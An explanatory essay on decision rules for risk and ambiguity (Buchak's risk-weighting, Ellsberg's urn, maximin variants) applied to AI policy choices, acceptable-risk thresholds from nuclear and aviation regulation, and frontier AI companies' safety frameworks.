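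The example also illustrates a criticism by Briggs, who argues that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a valuable way to simplify decisions. A government that maximizes expected utility can ignore any scenario that its policy doesn't affect. A risk-averse government following Buchak's rule has to estimate how likely that scenario is and how good it would be, since either could change the recommendation. Buchak replies to Briggs and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. She thinks their arguments fail but accepts that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

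### Putting the risk into the outcomes

Pettigrew objects that people who depart from expected utility no longer rank acts by their own best estimates of the acts' value. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he considers describing outcomes in more detail as a way to keep expected utility and still allow risk-averse choices.

In the Allais case, a person who draws ticket 1 in gamble C gets $0 and knows that she turned down a guaranteed $1 million. If $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, she will prefer D to C as long as that outcome is worth less than −9. She can still prefer A to B if she gives an ordinary $0 a utility of 0. In the AI example, an adviser could say that a catastrophe is worse if the government chose the policy that made it more likely. Centralizing then has the higher expected utility if a catastrophe after diffusion has a utility below −13 rather than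 0.

This fits some people well. A government might reasonably think it worse to have helped cause a disaster than to have suffered one. But −9 is a lot of regret, and some people who choose D may just want the guarantee.

The encyclopedia describes two general worries about the method. If an analyst can divide outcomes as finely as she likes, she can make almost any set of choices fit expected utility, so the theory rules out almost nothing. The theory may also require preferences about impossible outcomes, such as receiving $0 and regretting a lost guarantee in a lottery that never offered one. Savage's reply to the example of Mr. Smith had the same difficulty.

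Whether caution is represented in the risk function r or in the utilities of the outcomes may not matter to a government that only wants a recommendation, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what two advisers disagree about. Under Buchak's method, the advisers agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and differ in r, while under redescription they disagree about how bad it would be.

### Other rules for risk-averse people

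Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids reasonable choices, but they object to her replacement, partly because it violates an axiom called betweenness. Under this axiom, a person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them.

An adviser with a k of about 1.29 breaks this axiom in the worked example. Centralizing and diffusing are each worth about 92.83 to her, but a coin toss between them is worth only 92.58. The coin toss adds the possibility of ending up with restricted benefits when she could have had wide ones, and her rule penalizes that spread of results.

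Bottomley and Williamson also object that Buchak's rule treats risk the same way whether the stakes are a few cents or millions of dollars, because the function r depends only on probabilities. A person who happily bets small sums at fair odds but wants to be very careful about extinction has to express the difference through her utilities.

They prefer weighted-linear utility theory, which gives each outcome a weight w that depends on the outcome itself rather than its rank:

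Value = Σ p × w × u / Σ p × w

Suppose catastrophe has a weight of 2, tyranny a weight of 1.5, and both kinds of benefits a weight of 1. Centralizing is worth 94.55/1.03 = 91.80 and diffusing is worth 94.60/1.055 = 89.67, so this rule also favours centralizing. The rule satisfies betweenness, because mixing two options of equal value combines their numerators and denominators in the same proportions, which leaves the ratio unchanged. If tyranny and catastrophe swap both utilities and weights, diffusing is worth 93.72 and centralizing 88.76, so the rule favours diffusing. The choice again depends on which disaster is ranked worse, so this dependence isn't peculiar to Buchak's formula.

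Some people are so cautious that they care above all about the worst possible outcome. The classic rule for them is maximin, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. Maximin is useless in the worked example because catastrophe is possible under both policies, so they rank equally. This would be true even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion under one policy and 99% under the other.

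Easwaran has a better version, which gives Buchak's function r an infinite range. Buchak's r converts probabilities into weights between 0 and 1, and Easwaran shows that any other finite range would produce the same choices. With an infinite-range function such as −log(1 − p), the weight of each percentile of results grows without limit towards the worst one. A person with this attitude will always prefer the act with the better worst outcome, but if the worst outcomes are equal, the other outcomes can still decide the choice. In the worked example, both policies bring the same catastrophe in their worst 1% of cases, so it cancels out. Comparing the remaining percentiles with Easwaran's weights gives diffusing 8.4 points for its wider benefits and centralizing 74.8 points for its better results in the bad cases.

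Unlike maximin, this rule counts improvements anywhere in the gamble. But it still gives any chance of a worse worst case, however small, priority over everything else. A government that used it would have to choose a policy that makes everyone miserable over one that almost certainly makes everyone happy but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of something slightly worse than misery.

### Risk aversion and human extinction

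Risk-weighting can lead to a more disturbing conclusion when some possible futures are worse than extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies risk-weighting to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Pettigrew measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life and considers four possible futures.

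| Future | Utility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling in length or quality | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The miserable future might come about because a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else, so it resembles a lasting tyranny at its worst. A donor can support a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or one that works towards a quiet and painless end to humanity. Pettigrew assumes that each donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and that the other probabilities adjust in proportion.

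Under expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly better. The donation makes both long futures more likely, and since the happy one starts out 100 times as likely as the miserable one, it adds about a billion happy years on average.

With r(p) = p^1.5, the order reverses. The happy future is the best outcome, so its chance of 1 in 100,000 shrinks to a weight of about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst, so its chance of 1 in 10 million grows to a weight of about 1 in 7 million. The misery then counts for nearly five times as much as the happiness, and the donor does better to hasten extinction. With these numbers, the switch comes at k of about 1.41. Someone with that k would value a certain 38 as much as a coin flip between 0 and 100, which most people wouldn't call extreme.

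Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving money to end the human race. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' theory of value or their ethics, and he takes no side. Readers could equally conclude that something is wrong with risk-weighting.

The result also depends on guesses that nobody can check. With k at 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice again if the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, or if the happy future is three times as good as the miserable one is bad.

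In their reply in *The Monist* 107(2), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept, for the sake of argument, that a high degree of risk aversion is justified, but deny that it would justify hastening extinction. To make a miserable future less likely, they argue, people can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's risk attitude, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one than to extinction. Working against the causes of misery would also benefit people alive now.

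They add that trying to end humanity could make a miserable future more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. The other methods they consider are climate change, powerful weapons and dangerous advanced AI. Each could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off. AI, for instance, might take control away from humanity without wiping it out.

Both points are convincing about what people should do in practice, but they don't answer Pettigrew's comparison itself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options. A government can also face a version of his problem without anyone setting out to end humanity. If one AI policy carries more risk of extinction and another carries more risk of a cruel and permanent dictatorship, the government has to compare the same two outcomes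 to choose between them.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find that risk-weighting weakens an ordinary reason to keep humanity going, which is that it could prevent disasters elsewhere. For example, suppose civilizations on Earth and a nearby planet have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2 for a single planet, so a risk-averse person would rather end civilization on both. Humanity can't reach the other planet yet, but if it waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to do so. Waiting does no harm, and it might let people remove a gamble that is unacceptable under the theory.

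Yet going extinct immediately is worth −2, and waiting is worth −15.5. If humanity waits, the chance that the other planet becomes a utopia falls from 70% to 35%, and its weight falls from 0.49 to about 0.12. The chance of a dystopia also halves, from 30% to 15%, but its weight falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. So Buchak's theory requires a person who wants to avoid the gamble to give up the chance to prevent it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this is harder to excuse than avoiding free information, because waiting for a new ability can't mislead anyone. They leave open whether this result is a strong enough reason to abandon the theory.

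## Ambiguity attitude: choosing when probabilities are only ranges

Buchak's rule changes how much weight a probability gets, but it still requires an exact probability for every outcome. The worked example puts the chance of catastrophe under diffusion at 5%, but a real adviser might say only that it is between 2% and 8%. Economists call this ambiguity. People who agree on the range and the best guess within it can still choose differently.

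### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard test. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black has a chance below 1/3 and the second implies that it has a chance above 1/3.

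Dislike of risk can't explain this. All four bets pay either $100 or nothing, so the curvature of a person's utility function makes no difference. A person who follows Buchak's rule will also take whichever bet she thinks is more likely to win, however cautious she is about risk. People seem instead to dislike not knowing the chance of winning. Someone with this dislike could still happily bet a large sum on a fair coin.

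In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described the choices as deliberate and orderly, and argued that many reasonable people don't wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases. Savage himself made such choices when Ellsberg tested him.

### Rules for choosing within a range

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that a person with too little information to settle on one probability keeps a whole set of them in mind. She then judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

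Value(A) = min EU_P(A), for all P in C

Here C is the set of probability functions she considers possible. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, so the rule gives the common choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they obey certain axioms. One is a weaker version of independence, under which mixing each of two acts with the same guaranteed outcome doesn't reverse her preference between them. Another is uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, bets on black and on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0, but if she tosses a coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever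 is in the urn.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which averages the lowest and highest expected utilities:

Value(A) = (1 − α) × lowest EU + α × highest EU

The number α is between 0 and 1 and represents optimism. At α = 0 this is the worst-case rule.

In the AI example, suppose the chance of catastrophe under diffusion is between 2% and 8%, and the chance of tyranny under centralization is between 2% and 6%. The midpoints are the original 5% and 4%. As before, any change in the chance of a disaster changes the chance of benefits by the same amount in the opposite direction.

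| Policy | Lowest expected utility | At the midpoint | Highest expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centralizing, tyranny 2–6% | 92.61 | 93.75 | 94.89 |
| Diffusing, catastrophe 2–8% | 91.40 | 94.40 | 97.40 |
| Diffusing, catastrophe 4–6% | 93.40 | 94.40 | 95.40 |

An adviser who uses midpoints should diffuse. One who uses the worst-case rule should also diffuse if the range for the probability of catastrophe is 4–6%, but should centralize if it is 2–8%, because the worst-case value is then 92.61 for centralizing and 91.40 for diffusing. The worst-case choice changes to centralizing when the top of the range passes about 6.8%. An adviser who uses Hurwicz's rule with the 2–8% range should centralize if α is below about 0.33.

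Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility at the best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected utility across the range. The more a person trusts the best estimate, the more weight it gets. With the wider range, an adviser has to give the best estimate at least 65% of the weight to favour diffusing.

### Where the range comes from

Two advisers who both say "about 5%" may disagree because one dislikes ambiguity more, or because one sees a wider range of probabilities. A difference in ranges looks like a factual disagreement that better evidence could narrow, but a person's caution can also affect how wide their range is.

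In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, Weirich describes a procedure from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin in which this happens openly. A person lists the probabilities that her evidence doesn't rule out and ranks them by how well the evidence supports them. She drops the poorly supported ones and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. How many she drops depends on how willing she is to risk excluding the correct one. Suppose good evidence supports probabilities of 4–6% and one weak study supports 8%. A cautious adviser keeps the 8% and recommends centralized AI, while a bolder adviser who has read the same studies drops it and recommends sharing AI widely.

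Weirich prefers a rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one probability in the set. With a range of 2–8%, the rule permits both policies, since diffusing is better at 2% and centralizing is better at 8%. Weirich handles dislike of ambiguity by counting the risk a person takes as part of the outcome, much as Pettigrew counts regret.

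### Whether AI probabilities are too unreliable to use

These rules are useful only if the probability ranges have some basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of human extinction risk from AI are too poorly grounded for governments to rely on.

On one view of legitimacy, a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricts open models has to justify its risk estimate to the people who lose by the restriction. One could reply that people who would be exposed to a dangerous release can also ask for a justification, and that "nobody can measure the risk" is a weak one.

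Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster could justify a number. A car insurer can use records of similar drivers, but there is no record of events similar to human extinction from AI. They think extinct animals and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers help even without close precedents. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good result, but wars have many precedents, so it supports forecasting in general more than it supports forecasts of extinction from AI.

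A reliable theory could replace precedents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on future technology and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

That leaves personal judgments, which differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. If a government follows the worst-case rule and admits every sincere forecast into its range, the most alarmed forecaster decides the policy, though a supporter could say that the rule is meant for such wide disagreement.

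Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that identifying the worse forecaster by Brier score would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. Their conclusion that overestimates of rare events are undetectable seems too strong, because the trillion comes from mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would be good evidence of exaggeration, since correct forecasts would lead to that result only about 5% of the time. The real obstacle is that there aren't 300 events comparable to AI extinction, which is the problem of precedents again.

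Finally, they suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens.

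The point about scoring is weaker than the point about who becomes a forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that these rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of their range of belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her average is about 1.1%, which is far above the 0.1% she thinks most likely but is also the correct figure for calculating expected utility.

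Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. This objection seems right. The Metaculus reply contains a similar question about what range they have in mind.

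Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom, however accurate, doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that society shouldn't wait for proof of a grave danger before acting against it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes an argument of this kind about AI. It argues that urgent research and precautionary measures would be warranted if there were even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. It leaves open what the measures should be.

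A precise version of the principle has to specify a level of harm, a standard of evidence and a response. A strict one might be:

A decision-maker should reject an option if the evidence doesn't rule out a 1% or greater chance that it would cause mass death or lasting tyranny.

Critics object that such a principle forbids everything, and in the example they are correct. It forbids both diffusing AI, because the chance of catastrophe might be 8%, and centralizing it, because the chance of tyranny might be 6%. Doing nothing doesn't help, since somebody would still control AI.

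Changing any of the three parts can avoid the contradiction.

- If the principle mentions only mass death and ignores tyranny, it can favour centralizing, but only by leaving out the main objection to it.
- If it tolerates chances of up to 7%, it forbids diffusing and permits centralizing. At 5% it forbids both and at 10% it permits both, so somebody has to defend the numerical limit.
- If it requires only research and protective measures, it is compatible with either policy and doesn't choose between them.
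- If it tells the government to choose the option with the best worst case, it becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which always gives an answer when there are only two options.

The last version is probably the best of these for choosing between the two policies. It favours centralizing in the example, but as with risk-weighting, the result depends on how bad tyranny is. If tyranny has a utility below about 16, the rule favours diffusing.

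### Policies that do well across a range

A government may be able to avoid choosing an ambiguity attitude. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts the worst-case rule with a stricter standard, under which one act beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. With the wider range, neither policy beats the other by this standard. Diffusing would beat centralizing if everyone agreed that diffusing had at most a 4.5% chance of catastrophe, because it would then score at least 94.90, and centralizing never scores above 94.89.

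One approach is to make catastrophes less likely whoever holds AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor advocate resilience against catastrophic risks and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

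Suppose better vaccines and more secure software would halve the chance of catastrophe under either policy, but providing them would use up 0.4 units of utility. Diffusing would then score between 95.00 and 98.00, and centralizing between about 92.70 and 94.98. Diffusing's lowest score would be higher than centralizing's highest, so advisers with different ambiguity attitudes could agree on diffusing. If the defences removed only a tenth of the risk, an adviser who used the worst-case rule would still centralize. If the risk were already negligible, the defences would be worthwhile only if they had other uses, such as stopping natural epidemics and ordinary hackers.

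Reversible policies also do well across a range of probabilities, because a government can change them when it learns more. The philosopher Isaac Levi built this idea into a decision rule (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under his rule, a decision-maker first selects the options that are best under at least one probability in the set, then prefers those that keep the other selected options open. Both AI policies pass the first step, but publishing a model's weights rules out centralizing that model later.

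Suppose the government restricts AI while researchers find out whether the chance of catastrophe under diffusion is 2% or 8%. It considers the two equally likely, and will allow diffusion if the answer is 2% and keep the restriction if it is 8%. If waiting costs nothing, this plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 97.40 + 0.5 × 93.75 = 95.58, compared with 94.40 for diffusing immediately. Its worst case is 92.61, compared with 91.40. An adviser who uses best guesses and one who uses worst cases can therefore both support it.

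Waiting delays the benefits of sharing AI. For the adviser who uses best guesses, the plan is still better than immediate release if the delay loses less than 2.35 units of benefit when the government eventually shares the AI. However, the restriction may not be reversible, because whoever holds the temporary monopoly might refuse to give it up. If waiting brings the whole three-point increase in the risk of tyranny, the loss must be less than 0.55 units for the plan to remain better.

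Waiting is also useless if no news would change the policy. The Metaculus reply suggests asking people in advance how they would respond to particular events. In its example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. She gives such an attack a 1% chance. Another would only move from 10% to 10.2%, because he expects such an attack anyway. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The inconsistency would be much harder to notice if she had just called the risk "negligible". Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a record that others can check.

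## Acceptable-risk thresholds in industry and in frontier AI

Regulators of nuclear power stations and aircraft also have to act on uncertain estimates of rare disasters, and they usually set a risk threshold in advance. A threshold doesn't require a utility for every outcome, but someone has to choose the limit, the harms it covers and the unit it applies to. Any of these choices can determine whether the policy is to centralize AI or diffuse it, so people with different values may still disagree about the threshold.

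### How hazardous industries set limits

The British scheme sorts risks into three bands. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the figures for nuclear power. The risk is unacceptable if a plant gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in 1,000,000. In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

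Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. A safeguard that halves the risk would save 0.05 lives a year, worth $500,000 a year at $10 million per life. If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator probably has to buy it anyway, because twice the benefit is hardly a grossly disproportionate cost. If each person's risk were 1 in 5,000, the operator would have to reduce it or close the plant, whatever the cost.

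The British scheme therefore gives safety extra weight in the middle band and absolute priority in the top one. Critics of ALARP say that it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. It is vague, because someone has to judge when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

American aviation uses a much lower threshold, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 would average one about every 33 years.

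The worked example has no time period, so comparing it with the nuclear limits requires assumptions. Suppose its probabilities cover 20 years and a proliferation catastrophe would kill 15% of people. Diffusing AI then gives each person about a 1 in 2,700 chance per year of dying in a catastrophe, and centralizing gives about 1 in 13,000. By the nuclear standard, diffusing is unacceptable, and centralizing is tolerable if nobody can reasonably make it safer. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the chances rise to 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000, and both policies are unacceptable.

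This comparison leaves out two large considerations, lasting tyranny and the deaths AI could prevent. Lasting tyranny might kill few people, so a limit on deaths barely accounts for it. The nuclear limit also counts only the deaths a plant causes. If AI cut everyone's chance of dying from 1% to 0.5% a year, as in one of Jones's cases, a person could face a 1 in 2,700 risk from AI and still be much safer overall.

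### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues find three main ways to choose a risk limit: studying the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

The engineer Chauncey Starr introduced the first method in a 1969 paper. He assumed that a society gradually reaches an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies, so its past behaviour shows how much risk it will tolerate. He compared the death rate per hour of various activities with their benefits and concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. Taken literally, this would mean that people who would choose a 5% risk for themselves would accept only a 0.005% risk imposed by someone else. Most people have no say in whether a company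 releases a model, so the stricter figure seems more relevant to AI.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. A commuter who drives to work accepts the combination of cost, speed and danger because she prefers it to the alternatives. She might refuse the same risk the next day if a safer train line opened, so her choice doesn't show that she finds driving's death rate acceptable in general.

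Similarly, the first adviser in the worked example chooses to diffuse AI despite a 5% chance of catastrophe, because centralizing scores slightly lower. If the government could also provide the better vaccines and software considered earlier, diffusing AI with them would score 96.50, so she should reject the 5% risk she accepted before, even though her tolerance for risk hasn't changed. An observer who inferred from her first choice that 5% was acceptable would have set the limit too high.

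Fischhoff's point is an argument against any fixed limit, because how much risk is worth accepting depends on the alternatives. American nuclear regulators partly allowed for this by comparing nuclear power with coal, a competing source of electricity.

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but they disagree far more about limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Maritime regulators were more systematic. They used company revenues to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit because it would miss much of the value of scientific discoveries.

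### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk thresholds. These are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only for picking out models that need a closer look.

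A model's abilities are a better proxy for risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Companies that ask only whether a model could cause a disaster, and not how likely it is to do so, may set their capability thresholds too strictly.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the acceptable risk directly. A company can use the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it doesn't spend heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit before testing a model also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A regulator can set a limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

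The main difficulty is the one that Narayanan and Kapoor raised, that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Part of the reason is that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds in actual decisions. The procedure has three steps:

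1. State the acceptable level of risk.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, given particular safeguards.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 groups a year try to make a deadly pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 0.2%. A regulator allows a new model to raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the developer publishes the weights and all 20 groups use the model, it can raise each group's chance of success to at most 1.5 in 10,000 without exceeding the limit. If the developer keeps the weights private and screens users so that only two groups get access, the model can raise those groups' chances to at most 6 in 10,000.

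The same risk threshold therefore produces two capability thresholds. A developer could safely sell access to a model that makes success six times as likely, but could publish a model's weights only if the model made success at most one and a half times as likely. The gap depends entirely on how well screening works, which is a factual question. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, a single capability threshold wouldn't suit both uses.

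Koessler and colleagues think that even in this limited role, risk thresholds should only inform decisions. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or regulator, or run further tests. They accept that choosing a threshold involves hard value judgments, such as how to weigh harms against benefits and how cautious to be when estimates are poor, but argue that companies already make these judgments implicitly each time they release a model.

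Some experts doubt that older industries' approach to risk can work for AI at all. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, held a workshop on the question at the 2025 AI Action Summit. According to a summary on the OECD's AI website, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants pointed out that AI keeps changing, has many uses and has little accident data. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair reply about timing, but nobody can test a society's response to a new model thousands of times, as engineers can test a valve.

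*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, many of them from an OECD network. They generally agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes, that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, and that companies should disclose when a model crosses one. They didn't agree on what else companies should do then, or on how to justify a particular threshold. The survey didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. It is therefore better evidence of disagreement about the details than of support for using thresholds.

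### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but developers who don't sign still have to meet the law's requirements in some other way. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

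According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign the safety chapter commit to specifying criteria for accepting systemic risks and to judging whether the risks from their models are acceptable. They must then use that judgment to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. Each company chooses its own criteria, so two signatories could comply with very different tolerances for the same risk.

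*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for testing errors, later improvements in a model's abilities, and the possibility that users might evade safeguards. The paper finds that companies often leave such margins out.

The size of a margin can matter as much as the limit. In the worked example, centralizing has an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe, which is within a limit of 2%. If the government requires estimates to be at most half the limit, centralizing still just passes. If it requires them to be at most a third, both centralizing and diffusing fail. Two governments with the same limit and estimate could therefore decide differently because they have different attitudes to ambiguity.

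### What companies have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, one researcher scored the policies from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

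Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies describe the harm they want to avoid, but none states what probability of such harm it would accept.

| Company | Harm described | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Particular catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | An acceptable probability |
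| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | An acceptable probability, and any tolerance for loss of control |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An acceptable probability |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | Definitions of these terms, and any acceptance criteria for misaligned AI |

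Every release carries some chance of causing thousands of deaths, so a company that says it won't accept that outcome hasn't stated a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company describes a process for setting its tolerance, and almost none mentions seeking outside guidance on it.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so they can depend more on how much a company writes than on how careful it is. Stelling and colleagues also don't claim that any AI company could now meet the ideal their criteria describe. SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But readers can confirm the lack of stated probabilities from the policies themselves, without relying on the scores.

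Ziosi and colleagues explain that if a company ties its safeguards to a model's level of ability rather than to a probability of harm, it has no clear way to show that the safeguards are strong enough.

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 shows how companies use their thresholds under pressure. The company dropped its commitment to pause on its own, a change that Stelling and colleagues say it explained at length. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

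A change of forecast could lead to this revision even if the company's tolerance for risk stayed the same, though critics could read it as a higher tolerance. Suppose a pause forgoes 0.5 units of benefit. If rivals would pause too, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, which is worth 1 unit in the worked example. If they wouldn't, pausing lowers the chance only to 4.9%, which is worth 0.1 units. A company with the same values in both cases should pause only if its rivals would too.

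OpenAI had committed to halt further development at its "Critical" capability thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had already paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI released the model with restrictions in September. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

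Crossing the threshold led to stricter safeguards, staged access and only a partial halt. This may have been sensible, but outsiders can't easily judge it against a policy that didn't include an acceptable probability of severe harm. It also partly centralized the most dangerous abilities, because a few people have them and everyone else has a weaker version.

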